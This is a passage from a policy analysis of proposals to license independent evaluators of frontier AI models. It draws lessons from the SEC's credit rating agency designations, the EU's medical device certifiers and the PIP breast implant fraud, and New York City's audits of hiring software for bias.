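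Some audit work is already mature enough to license. An auditor can check from records and interviews whether a developer ran the tests promised in its framework, who saw the results, and who approved the release. Security auditors in other industries already know how to check that staff can open only the files they need, that temporary accounts expire, and that no single person can both approve and carry out a sensitive change. These controls may not protect a model from a foreign intelligence service, but competent auditors would largely agree on whether the company had put them in place.

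In this respect the FRONTIER Act licenses the wrong group. It requires a licence for the people who judge whether precautions are adequate, though accepted methods for doing so hardly exist, and leaves the compliance audit, for which an examination would be easiest to write, to anyone with "demonstrated competence". The bill's sponsors could reply that the most difficult and consequential judgments need the most careful choice of evaluator. That is a good reason to vet those evaluators for independence, security and general skill, but such vetting wouldn't enable an official to find that their methods ensure an acceptable level of risk.

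The state of the science therefore supports a limited licence better than it supports either the FRONTIER Act's adequacy finding or Anthropic's ban on official standards. A sensible first licence would cover compliance, security, and the right to conduct and report model tests, but not judgments about whether a model is safe.

### The burden of proof

Some campaigners who want to halt the development of superintelligence object to frontier evaluation itself, whether or not the evaluators are licensed. They argue that it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A developer may build and release a model unless an outsider, often working at public or charitable expense, shows that it is dangerous. Yet evaluators admit that their tests can't establish that a model is safe. The campaigners think that if experts warn that a company's work could kill everybody, the company should have to prove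 that it won't. They also think that officially recognising evaluators would make the present arrangement look respectable and draw money and talent away from the campaign for stricter laws.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when tests are poor. Suppose an evaluator reports that it can't tell whether a model would help somebody make a weapon. The developer may release the model if the public bears the burden, but must keep it in the laboratory if the developer does. Perfect tests would lead to the same decision under either rule, but with the tests available in 2026, the choice of rule could decide many cases.

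But evaluation doesn't determine who bears the burden of proof. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. That system needs competent testers at least as much as one in which the government has to prove harm. A law that required AI developers to show that their models are safe would also need someone other than the developer to check the evidence, and legislators may find such a law easier to pass if evaluators already exist. The objection therefore applies more to the rules for releasing a model than to the recognition of evaluators.

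It does apply to the release rules in both federal bills, which require the government to justify stopping a model. Neither bill lets an inconclusive evaluation delay a release.

Congress could change that without deciding whether to license evaluators. For example, it could bar a developer from releasing a model until an evaluator had completed an agreed set of tests, and require the developer to resolve any remaining doubt. How much doubt to tolerate would still be a political choice. If the law demanded near certainty that a model could not cause a catastrophe, no developer could satisfy it with present methods, and the law would amount to a ban on new frontier models. The campaigners would welcome a ban, but most supporters of evaluator licensing are not proposing one.

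## Credit rating agencies and the protection of incumbents

Even a licence limited to work that officials can judge would affect who gets that work, perhaps for decades. Critics expect licensing to protect the first evaluators to qualify, and credit rating is a good test of this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has given certain rating agencies official status since 1975. Its list of these agencies was nearly closed at first and later became fairly open.

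A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The safest bonds are graded AAA, and the higher grades are called "investment grade". S&P, Moody's and Fitch, known as the big three, issue most ratings. Like a frontier evaluator, a rating agency is a private organisation whose judgment the public relies on, and the company it judges usually pays its fee.

### How a phrase became a licence

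In 1975 the SEC changed its rule on how much of their own money securities brokers must hold in reserve, allowing them to hold less against bonds with good ratings. Since anybody could have set up an agency and handed out good ratings, the SEC counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO). The SEC acknowledged in 2005 that it had adopted the term solely for this rule and had never defined it. SEC staff made clear in a March 1976 letter that it meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

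Some invented figures illustrate what NRSRO status was worth. Suppose a broker with $100 million of bonds must reserve $5 million if an NRSRO rates them investment grade and $15 million if not. The rating frees $10 million. At a cost of capital of 8 per cent, that saves the broker $800,000 a year, even if the broker thinks the agency's analysis is worthless. An agency without the status could still publish its opinions, as an unlicensed evaluator could under the FRONTIER Act, but an equally good rating from it would not reduce the broker's reserve.

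Officials later used the phrase in many other rules, and private parties wrote it into contracts. Finance researchers have found that soon after an agency gains the status, its ratings begin to affect the borrowing costs of the companies it rates.

To join the list, an agency needed a letter in which the SEC's staff promised not to object if brokers relied on its ratings. The staff mainly considered whether the big users of ratings already accepted the agency. A newcomer could hardly win that acceptance, because its ratings did not affect how much those users had to hold in reserve. The SEC asked for comments on formal procedures in 1994 and proposed a definition in 1997, but never acted on the proposal, according to a later SEC release.

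SEC staff recognised nine rating agencies in 30 years, and mergers reduced these to five, according to a rule proposal from the SEC (2005). The staff had recognised two of the five only recently, the Canadian agency DBRS in February 2003 and the insurance specialist A.M. Best in March 2005, SEC records show. In 2002, therefore, the list held the same three agencies as in 1976. All three had rated the energy company Enron investment grade until days before its bankruptcy in December 2001, and none lost its official status as a result.

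### The failure on mortgage securities

The agencies' worst failure came a few years later. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into a security and sold claims on it in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layer lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted, and the agencies usually rated it AAA. Banks then bundled the riskier layers of many such securities and divided the new bundle into layers again.

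The new top layer was safe only if the bonds beneath it were unlikely to fail together. For example, a top layer might be backed by ten bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing, and lose money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten bonds depend on the same housing market and always fail together, it is 1 in 20, about 50 times higher. In their models, the agencies treated the failures as more independent than they were, and no recent nationwide collapse in house prices had exposed the mistake.

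The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, found that Moody's downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The commission called the big three rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", a verdict that their small rival Egan-Jones quotes in a press release.

### How much of the failure the licence caused

Critics of the agencies blame their official status, their weak models, and the fact that issuers paid them, but a licence created only the official status.

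Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' printed manuals. Bond issuers then began paying instead, before the SEC had given any agency official status. According to the magazine Regulation (2002), the main cause was probably cheap photocopying, which let investors read manuals they hadn't bought. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970 also made bond buyers nervous, so issuers became willing to pay to have their bonds certified.

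The weak models didn't come from the licence either. Banks and insurers without any such status made similar assumptions about housing and lost fortunes.

The same three agencies rated ordinary corporate bonds, with the same official status and the same practice of charging issuers, yet those ratings held up far better. Official status and issuer payment therefore cannot explain the mortgage failure by themselves. Unlike corporate bonds, mortgage securities were new and came from a small number of banks. A bank with a new deal every month could take it to whichever agency was easiest to satisfy, while a manufacturer that sold bonds every few years had much less power over its agency.

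The official status made matters worse by creating demand for the agencies' ratings. Many investors needed an NRSRO's rating to satisfy their own regulators, so they would buy a AAA security without asking whether the grade was accurate. Because the list was closed, a sceptical outsider could not offer a rating that met this requirement. But a longer list might not have prevented the disaster, because it would have given the banks more agencies to choose from.

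Frontier evaluation already has new products, immature methods and a few powerful customers. A licence would add compulsory demand, which is most worrying for the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment because developers would have to buy an opinion that present methods can't support. A licence to check whether a company followed its own procedures would be much closer to the corporate bond case.

### What happened when the SEC opened the list

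The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the staff letters with a formal application. Large investors who use the applicant's ratings must vouch for them. The SEC must then register the applicant unless it finds that the applicant lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity, or would deserve suspension. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and an SEC staff report (2025) warns that registration is not a "seal of approval". Although it is called registration, this is a light licence, because the SEC checks applicants' resources and some rules still accept ratings only from registered agencies.

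The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened the rules on conflicts of interest and internal controls. It also required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations, according to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. The state regulators still use NRSRO ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs.

The dates in the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* and the earlier letters give this count:

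| Date | Agencies with official status | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 3 | SEC staff name Moody's, S&P and Fitch |
| 2002 | 3 | Mergers have absorbed four later additions |
| April 2005 | 5 | DBRS and A.M. Best have joined |
| September 2007 | 7 | Two Japanese agencies have joined; registration begins |
| June 2008 | 10 | Three small American agencies have registered |
| January 2026 | 11 | Three more have joined and two have left |

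The number of agencies more than tripled after 2002, but the big three kept most of the business. They held 98.8 per cent of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023. They also took 91.9 per cent of the industry's revenue in 2023. No firm applied to register as an agency in 2024.

The big three's overall share of ratings makes the newcomers look weaker than they are. More than three-quarters of outstanding ratings are for government bonds, including many small municipal issues, and the big three rate almost all of those. Without government bonds, their share falls to about 79 per cent. In securities backed by loans and other assets it is 67 per cent, and A.M. Best has more insurance ratings than any of them. *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Kroll, which grew out of one of the small agencies registered in 2008, led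 the rating of mortgage-backed securities in 2025.

### Reputation, scale and a 30-year head start

The big three should have lost much more business when the closed list was opened if it had been their only protection. Reputation is also a barrier. The Californian public pension fund CalPERS accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several investment programmes, and similar limits at other state pension funds affect over $1 trillion, according to Open Banker. Some bond indices also admit only bonds that particular agencies have rated, so funds that track those indices have no reason to buy the others.

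The big three also benefit from scale. They employ about 81 per cent of all analysts at registered agencies and can spread the cost of compliance over far more ratings than smaller agencies can. The SEC has conceded that its rules under Dodd-Frank could make entry harder, so the 2010 reform may have partly undone the 2006 one.

Defenders of licensing can argue that the SEC chose these three agencies because everybody already used them, and that the market was concentrated before the licence and stayed concentrated after the list opened. That is a good argument, but the closed list gave investors another 30 years to get used to relying on the big three, and pension funds wrote that reliance into their investment rules. Nobody can tell from the market after 2007 how it would have looked if the SEC had published clear entry criteria in 1975. The safest conclusion is that an early licence can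 have effects that a later reform does not reverse.

Newcomers did best with newer products, where the big three had less of an established reputation. DBRS and Kroll led the rating of securities backed by unsecured consumer loans in 2022 and 2023. Frontier evaluation might be easier for newcomers to enter than municipal bond rating for the same reason, since the best tests may be useless on models released a year or two later.

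Official status can also help a newcomer. Insurers increasingly use private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer or selected investors. Small and medium agencies issue over 80 per cent of the private ratings on insurers' investments. A pension fund can insist on a rating from one of the three best-known agencies, but the state regulators' rule also accepts ratings from little-known ones. Similarly, an openly granted licence might lead a developer to hire an unknown evaluator instead of a famous one.

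More rating agencies don't guarantee better ratings when customers prefer generous ones. An NAIC study found that smaller agencies' private ratings were notably higher on average than the association's own, according to a press report in the *ESMA public response annex*. Kroll called the research "statistically unsound". SEC examiners separately found that one small agency's performance measures rewarded analysts for producing ratings as fast as possible, without regard to quality.

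The SEC still has a good deal of discretion. In 2013 it revoked Egan-Jones's registration to rate government and asset-backed securities, and Egan-Jones reapplied in October 2025, SEC documents show. In March 2026 the SEC doubted whether Egan-Jones had adequate "financial and managerial resources", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC rejected the application in August, and Egan-Jones responded by explaining how it still hopes to register.

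Yet Demotech, an agency with three analysts, is on the SEC's list. It registered only to rate insurance companies, so it doesn't need the staff to rate anything else. The FRONTIER Act offers no such limited licence.

### How many evaluators the frontier market could support

Licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would have far fewer customers than rating agencies do. Only developers above the bill's top threshold would need an IVO. Five companies almost certainly qualify: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia meet the financial test, because the U.S. House text counts a whole corporate group's revenue and AI spending together. They would also qualify if they have trained a large enough model, so the likely total is five to eight developers.

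Each of them needs only one IVO, so five developers can't provide work for more than five IVOs unless some hire a second voluntarily. Costs probably reduce the number further. An IVO must cover every kind of catastrophic risk before it can serve anyone. Suppose this capacity costs $20 million a year, each client costs another $5 million to assess, and each pays $15 million. The number of clients an IVO needs to break even is:

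$20 million / ($15 million − $5 million) = 2

Five developers would then support two IVOs, and eight would support four. These costs are guesses, but the limit of one IVO per developer doesn't depend on them. If the fee rose to $25 million, which a company that has spent $10 billion on AI could easily afford, an IVO could survive on one client. Five developers would then support five IVOs, each of which would have to close if its only client left.

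The SEC has a rule against this sort of dependence. An agency may not rate a client that paid for the rating and supplied 10 per cent or more of the agency's revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC considers even 10 per cent "very high", because such a client could exercise substantial influence, as an order from the SEC (2026) explains. If all clients paid the same, an IVO would need 11 of them to comply. The frontier market cannot come close:

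| Very large developers | IVOs sharing them | Share of an IVO's fees from each client |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 33% or 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |

Even a single IVO that served all eight developers would break the SEC's rule, and adding more IVOs would make each more dependent on its clients. Congress can't have many competing IVOs that can each afford to lose a client unless they earn most of their money from other work. An IVO with one $15 million client would need total revenue of more than $150 million, so over $135 million would have to come from other sources. For comparison, the Morningstar division that includes DBRS, which has about 500 analysts, took in $215 million in 2023.

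The SEC has faced a milder version of this problem. Kroll and Morningstar entered the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages, where a few banks arranged most of the deals, and neither could stay under the 10 per cent limit. The SEC gave them temporary exemptions in 2011 and 2012 and extended each one twice, to give them time to build up other business. It refused Egan-Jones a similar exemption in March 2026, partly because Egan-Jones already had a wide range of possible clients.

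Temporary exemptions would work less well for IVOs, because they have no larger market of very large developers to grow into. They could take on compliance audits for smaller developers, government contracts or charitable grants. The SEC also explained the refusal by noting that Kroll and Morningstar had published their ratings and that several agencies usually rated the same deal, so outsiders could spot a suspiciously generous rating. For frontier evaluators, publication and repeat assessments by a second IVO are more realistic protections than a revenue cap.

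### Whether the market would concentrate anyway

Supporters of licensing can reply that the small number of evaluators has little to do with the licence. Five developers would support only a few full-service evaluators under Anthropic's draft too, and the big three dominated credit rating both before and after the closed list. They are right about the number of firms. Frontier evaluation would be a small market under any rules, so critics are wrong to say that a licence would shrink a crowded one.

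Licensing affects which firms evaluate frontier AI and how easily a better one can replace them. If a university group with a better test had to wait ten months for a decision on its application, as the credit rating agency Egan-Jones did, developers might release several new models in the meantime. The group could start sooner as a subcontractor to a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), but it would depend on a firm it had hoped to replace.

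Making it easier for new evaluators to enter the market won't make evaluators more careful if developers prefer lenient ones. Easier entry is therefore useful mainly when combined with a check on quality that developers don't control.

Most of the protection the SEC gave the big three came from avoidable mistakes. It could have published its criteria in 1975, and it could have let specialists qualify for one kind of rating at a time, as it does now. The FRONTIER Act repeats the second mistake and leaves the criteria to regulations. It also adds a new risk, because licensing a single IVO, even one with room for only one client, would start the one-year clock for every very large developer. If no other IVO qualified during that year, the first could charge almost any price to the developers it had room for, and the rest would have nobody to hire. Congress could prevent this by starting the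 clock only when the licensed IVOs together had room for all the developers, though the first assessments would then arrive even later.

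## Medical device certifiers: false assurance and shortage

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies decide whether a pacemaker or a breast implant may go on sale. A national government designates a company as competent and notifies the European Commission and the other member states, hence the name. The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it. If the body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. Makers of the simplest devices certify themselves.

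This designation is a licence, because a manufacturer cannot sell a device with a certificate from any other company. As in the FRONTIER Act's system, the government licenses the assessor, and the company being assessed chooses and pays it. But a notified body can keep a device off the market by withholding the certificate, whereas an IVO under the FRONTIER Act could only report and recommend.

Europe ran this system under light rules for two decades, and that period provides the critics' best evidence that an official mark can give false assurance. Europe then tightened the rules sharply, which caused a shortage of certifiers that has lasted for years.

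### The proposal to copy TÜV

Some of the best-known notified bodies belong to TÜV, a family of German inspection companies that also test cars and industrial equipment. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) offers TÜV as a model for AI. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This association grew into the first TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to create something similar before their first disaster.

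Under their plan, each leading developer would pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. To qualify, assessors would need good security of their own and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems. They would also have to change clients after a set period. Formal accreditation would come later, once the field had clear standards.

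The plan takes the choice of assessor away from the developer, and it could start without a government licence. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron as a warning, because its auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company it was supposed to check. They don't discuss the best-known failure of a TÜV company, which did not require a corrupt motive.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked and what it missed

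Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants, hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting its products. TÜV Rheinland approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified the design 19 days later. The file specified a medical silicone gel from the supplier Nusil.

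From October 2002, PIP used a cheaper, unapproved gel in many of its implants. A police investigation later found that its staff removed the evidence before TÜV Rheinland's annual inspections, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*. They had time because the auditors always announced their visits in advance. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) attributes the fraud's long success to these announced audits and the lack of laboratory tests on the implants. The law had allowed notified bodies to make surprise visits, but none had ever made one.

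The fraud was also visible in PIP's purchasing records. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest court for civil cases, PIP made about 20,000 of the implants in 2004 but bought no Nusil gel at all that year. If each implant held 300 grams of gel, it would have needed:

20,000 × 0.3 kg = 6,000 kg

PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not invent purchases of the approved one. TÜV Rheinland's auditors inspected the purchasing department in November 2004 and on later visits, and did not notice that six tonnes of the main ingredient were missing.

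TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) maintains that the company's role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products", and points out that the French criminal courts recognised the company as a victim of PIP's fraud. In the civil case, TÜV Rheinland's lawyers argued that comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have to pick out one gel among PIP's many raw materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This would be a good answer if PIP had bought 10 per cent too little gel, but PIP had bought none for a year.

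Doctors' reports of an unusual number of ruptures eventually exposed the fraud. The French medical safety agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010, found the wrong gel and recalled the implants before the end of the month. Up to 400,000 women worldwide had received them. In 2014 an EU scientific committee found no convincing medical reason to remove intact PIP implants, so the physical harm was probably smaller than people first feared. But regulators reported that about a quarter of the implants surgeons removed had ruptured.

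### What the courts decided

One of the patients, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German judges asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a patient could claim compensation from one.

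A notified body that doesn't have to read the business records may never see the evidence in them. The French judges avoided this problem because TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department.

It still took the French courts ten years to reach a firm view. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015 (Medical Xpress, 2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that German courts had rejected every claim they decided before the question went to the EU court.

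In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance. The missing gel was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. The appeal court had concluded that such a visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud, which means the fraud could have ended more than five years earlier. But the Cour de cassation overturned the order to compensate for the whole period from April 2001, because the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. It sent the remaining issues to an appeal court in Lyon.

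Individual awards have been modest. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women won between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, 13 years after the recall. The French courts could at least hold a certifier responsible for carelessness, but the FRONTIER Act's immunity would protect a licensed evaluator that missed an equally obvious sign.

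### How an honest mark can mislead

TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's design and procedures, roughly as its certificates implied. But a patient who heard that her implants carried an official European mark could easily have assumed that somebody had also tested them, unless she had read the directive, which did not require anyone to test implants.

The certificate also covered only a particular model. In 2021 an appeal court in southern France refused to consider the claims of 6,205 women because their documents did not establish that they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It admitted the claims of 13,456 others. A patient choosing an implant would be unlikely to think to ask which of a company's silicone implants the certificate covered.

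A certification mark with a narrow scope may still be useful, but it does harm when other people stop checking because of it. Suppose that of 100 manufacturers, ten are careless and two are dishonest, and that a dishonest manufacturer does ten times as much harm as a careless one. Certifiers who inspect procedures stop nine of the careless manufacturers but neither of the dishonest ones. Hospitals that test samples stop half of each group.

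| Who checks | Careless manufacturers still selling | Dishonest manufacturers still selling | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals only | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Certifiers only | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 10.5 |

In this invented example, the certifiers let through half as many bad manufacturers as the hospitals do, but they miss the worst cases. If the hospitals stop testing once the certifiers start, total harm therefore rises from 15 to 21. If the hospitals keep testing, it falls to 10.5. If the difference in harm between the worst cases and the rest were smaller, the certifiers would do better than the hospitals even on their own. So the case against an official mark depends on how many other checks it displaces and what it fails to cover.

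PIP is only partial evidence of displacement. Nobody tested the implants in a laboratory while they carried the mark, but we can't tell whether hospitals would have tested them without it. The case is much stronger evidence that a product can keep its mark for years even though the check behind it leaves out the main danger.

### Making the certifiers qualify again

The EU began its reforms without changing the law. Each government had previously judged its own applicants under very general criteria. From January 2013 to November 2014, joint teams carried out 25 assessments of notified bodies in 23 countries, according to the European Commission. Clinica's *EU notified body joint assessments* reported that some of the bodies could not show that their staff were properly qualified. The Commission also told notified bodies to start making surprise visits.

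A new regulation in 2017 then required every notified body to qualify again under stricter rules. About 80 had certified medical devices in 2012, though some had stopped before the regulation passed. Only 18 had qualified by 2020, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' association. Diagnostic tests come under a separate regulation. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, found at an early stage that only half of the 20 existing bodies that certified these tests had applied to qualify under it.

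The number of certifiers recovered slowly. The first three counts below, for the end of 2020, 2022 and 2023, come from Team-NB. The other figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded.

| Date | Certifiers qualified under the new rules | Applications received so far | Certificates issued so far |
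|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 18 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap between applications and certificates overstates the queue, because the applications include refusals, withdrawals and requests to change existing certificates, but the queue was still serious. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives the average time to designate a notified body as 842 days. It also lists 21,376 certificates issued under the old rules as due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. At their current pace, the certifiers expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then. A manufacturer whose old certificate expired before the new one arrived would have had to stop selling the device, and hospitals could have run short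 of devices that worked well.

The EU responded by moving the deadlines. It had already postponed the start of the medical device regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In January 2022 it delayed the rules for diagnostic tests, with new deadlines from 2025 to 2028. In March 2023 it extended the May 2024 deadline for manufacturers of existing devices to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for lower-risk ones. EUbusiness reported that the Commission later proposed more time for diagnostic tests. As of December 2026, the first of the extended deadlines for medical devices is still a year away.

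Each extension prolonged certificates issued under the rules that the reform was meant to replace. The 2023 extension also revived some that had already expired. It came with conditions, including that the manufacturer had taken steps towards a new certificate. Certifiers had also been under closer supervision since 2013. But the Commission postponed the first full reassessment of the newly qualified notified bodies to save staff time, so the shortage of certifiers led to less checking of the certifiers.

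Manufacturers were also partly responsible, because many applied late or sent in incomplete files. In February 2026 only 14 of the 52 notified bodies reported that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Certifiers seem to have room now, since 48 of the 52 were accepting new clients at the end of 2025, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. But certification is still slow. About half of the bodies that certify both a product and its maker's quality system take 13 to 18 months, and most of the others take longer. TÜV Rheinland's 19-day review of PIP's design was surely too short. However, more than half of European device companies have cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to a study for the Commission that RAPS describes.

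Europe therefore made it too easy to become a certifier, and then suddenly too hard. At first, patients relied on certificates that covered less than they supposed. After the change, too few certifiers were left to replace the old certificates, so officials had to keep them in force.

The shortage doesn't prove that the stricter rules were wrong, and nobody can count the frauds they have prevented. But much of PIP's fraud could have been stopped without them. TÜV Rheinland was an experienced certifier that qualified again under the new regulation, so it would probably have passed a harder entrance test in 1997. Notified bodies had no duty to make surprise visits or test samples, and the EU could have imposed that duty without making them all reapply at once.

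### What carries over to frontier AI

The public could misread an evaluator's approval of an AI company as easily as patients misread the CE mark. A bank or hospital choosing an AI model might take a clean compliance audit under the Illinois law to mean that independent experts had found the model safe. A federal licence would make that mistake more likely, because the government would be endorsing the auditor. The obvious remedy is to state the audit's limits in the first line of the published summary and on the licence.

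A developer could also make a substitution like PIP's, by giving the evaluator one version of a model and selling another, or by weakening the safeguards after the evaluation. If the product is on public sale, evaluators can check for this by opening ordinary accounts without telling the developer and repeating some of their tests. This is much easier than arriving unannounced at a factory, but it doesn't work for models that only the developer's staff use. For those, an IVO could use its access rights under the FRONTIER Act without first having evidence that something was wrong, which is a stronger position than TÜV Rheinland's.

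A shortage of qualified people is also likely, but its effects would be different. At the end of 2025, Europe's notified bodies employed the equivalent of 4,897 full-time assessors to serve more than 13,000 clients under the medical device regulation alone. IVOs would have only a handful of clients, so they would not face thousands of files, but they would have trouble getting licensed at all.

Suppose again that the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027 and the licensing rules appeared at the end of June. If the first licence then took 842 days, Europe's average designation time, it would arrive in October 2029. Developers would have until October 2030 to retain an IVO, and the first assessment might not be due until April 2031. An American office with a handful of applicants should be faster than a system that needs several governments to cooperate, but it would have to be much faster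 for IVOs to assess the models that worry people today.

The comparison fails because AI models change faster than implants. The design certificate that PIP received in 2004 was valid for five years, which is reasonable for an implant whose design stays the same. Leading AI developers replace their best models within months, so a certificate that took 15 months to obtain would often describe a model that few people still used. Licensing the evaluator avoids part of this problem because the licence can outlast any one model, but the public would rely on the evaluator's findings, which can't outlast the model they describe.

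Medical device certifiers also have tests that give definite answers. A laboratory can establish whether an implant contains the approved gel, just as an engineer can pressurize a boiler to see whether it holds. In the European failure, certifiers did not use good tests that already existed. A surprise visit to an AI company could confirm that the evaluator had seen the right model, but people might still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

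Europe eased its shortage of certifiers by extending existing certificates. Most of the devices covered had been in use for years, so doctors had some idea how they behaved. AI regulators would lack this option because a new frontier model has no such record. If licensed evaluators were scarce, Congress would have to waive the assessment or let unlicensed evaluators carry it out. The Commission wrote its 2023 extension in such a hurry that it skipped the usual impact assessment. Congress would do better to choose between its two options in advance, or to let evaluators qualify gradually, as the US defence department did with its cybersecurity assessors.

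## What a credential adds: audits in New York City and Gujarat

Europe's officially approved certifiers missed PIP's fraud, but nobody can tell how unapproved companies would have done. Two other audit regimes come closer to isolating what a credential adds. New York City requires outside audits of hiring software and lets almost anyone perform them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories must hire pollution auditors from an officially approved list. A randomised experiment there changed how those auditors were assigned, paid and supervised, but not their approval.

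### What New York City's audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and the rules that followed in 2023 bar employers from using software to score, rank or screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The audit compares how the software treats men and women, people of different races, and each combination of sex and race.

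The main calculation is simple. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 100 of the men and 36 of the women. The rates are 50 and 36 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is:

0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72

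American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software scores 0.3 complies once it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

When software gives applicants a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cutoff. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. Even an excellent auditor who followed the city's formula would report a ratio of 1.

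The rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the software company during the audit. The Future of Privacy Forum had urged the city to "establish standards for auditors", in a letter included in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*. The final rules contain no standards of competence, so auditors don't have to show that they know any statistics. Even Illinois's AI law requires more, namely "demonstrated competence".

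The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the impact ratios. It must also say how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

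### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. The rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test, so two companies could use identical software and one could declare itself exempt because its managers also read the applications. An employer that posts nothing may have no such software, may consider itself exempt, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation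 "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a good reason to hide a bad result, because an impact ratio below 0.8 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing an audit at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports they collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

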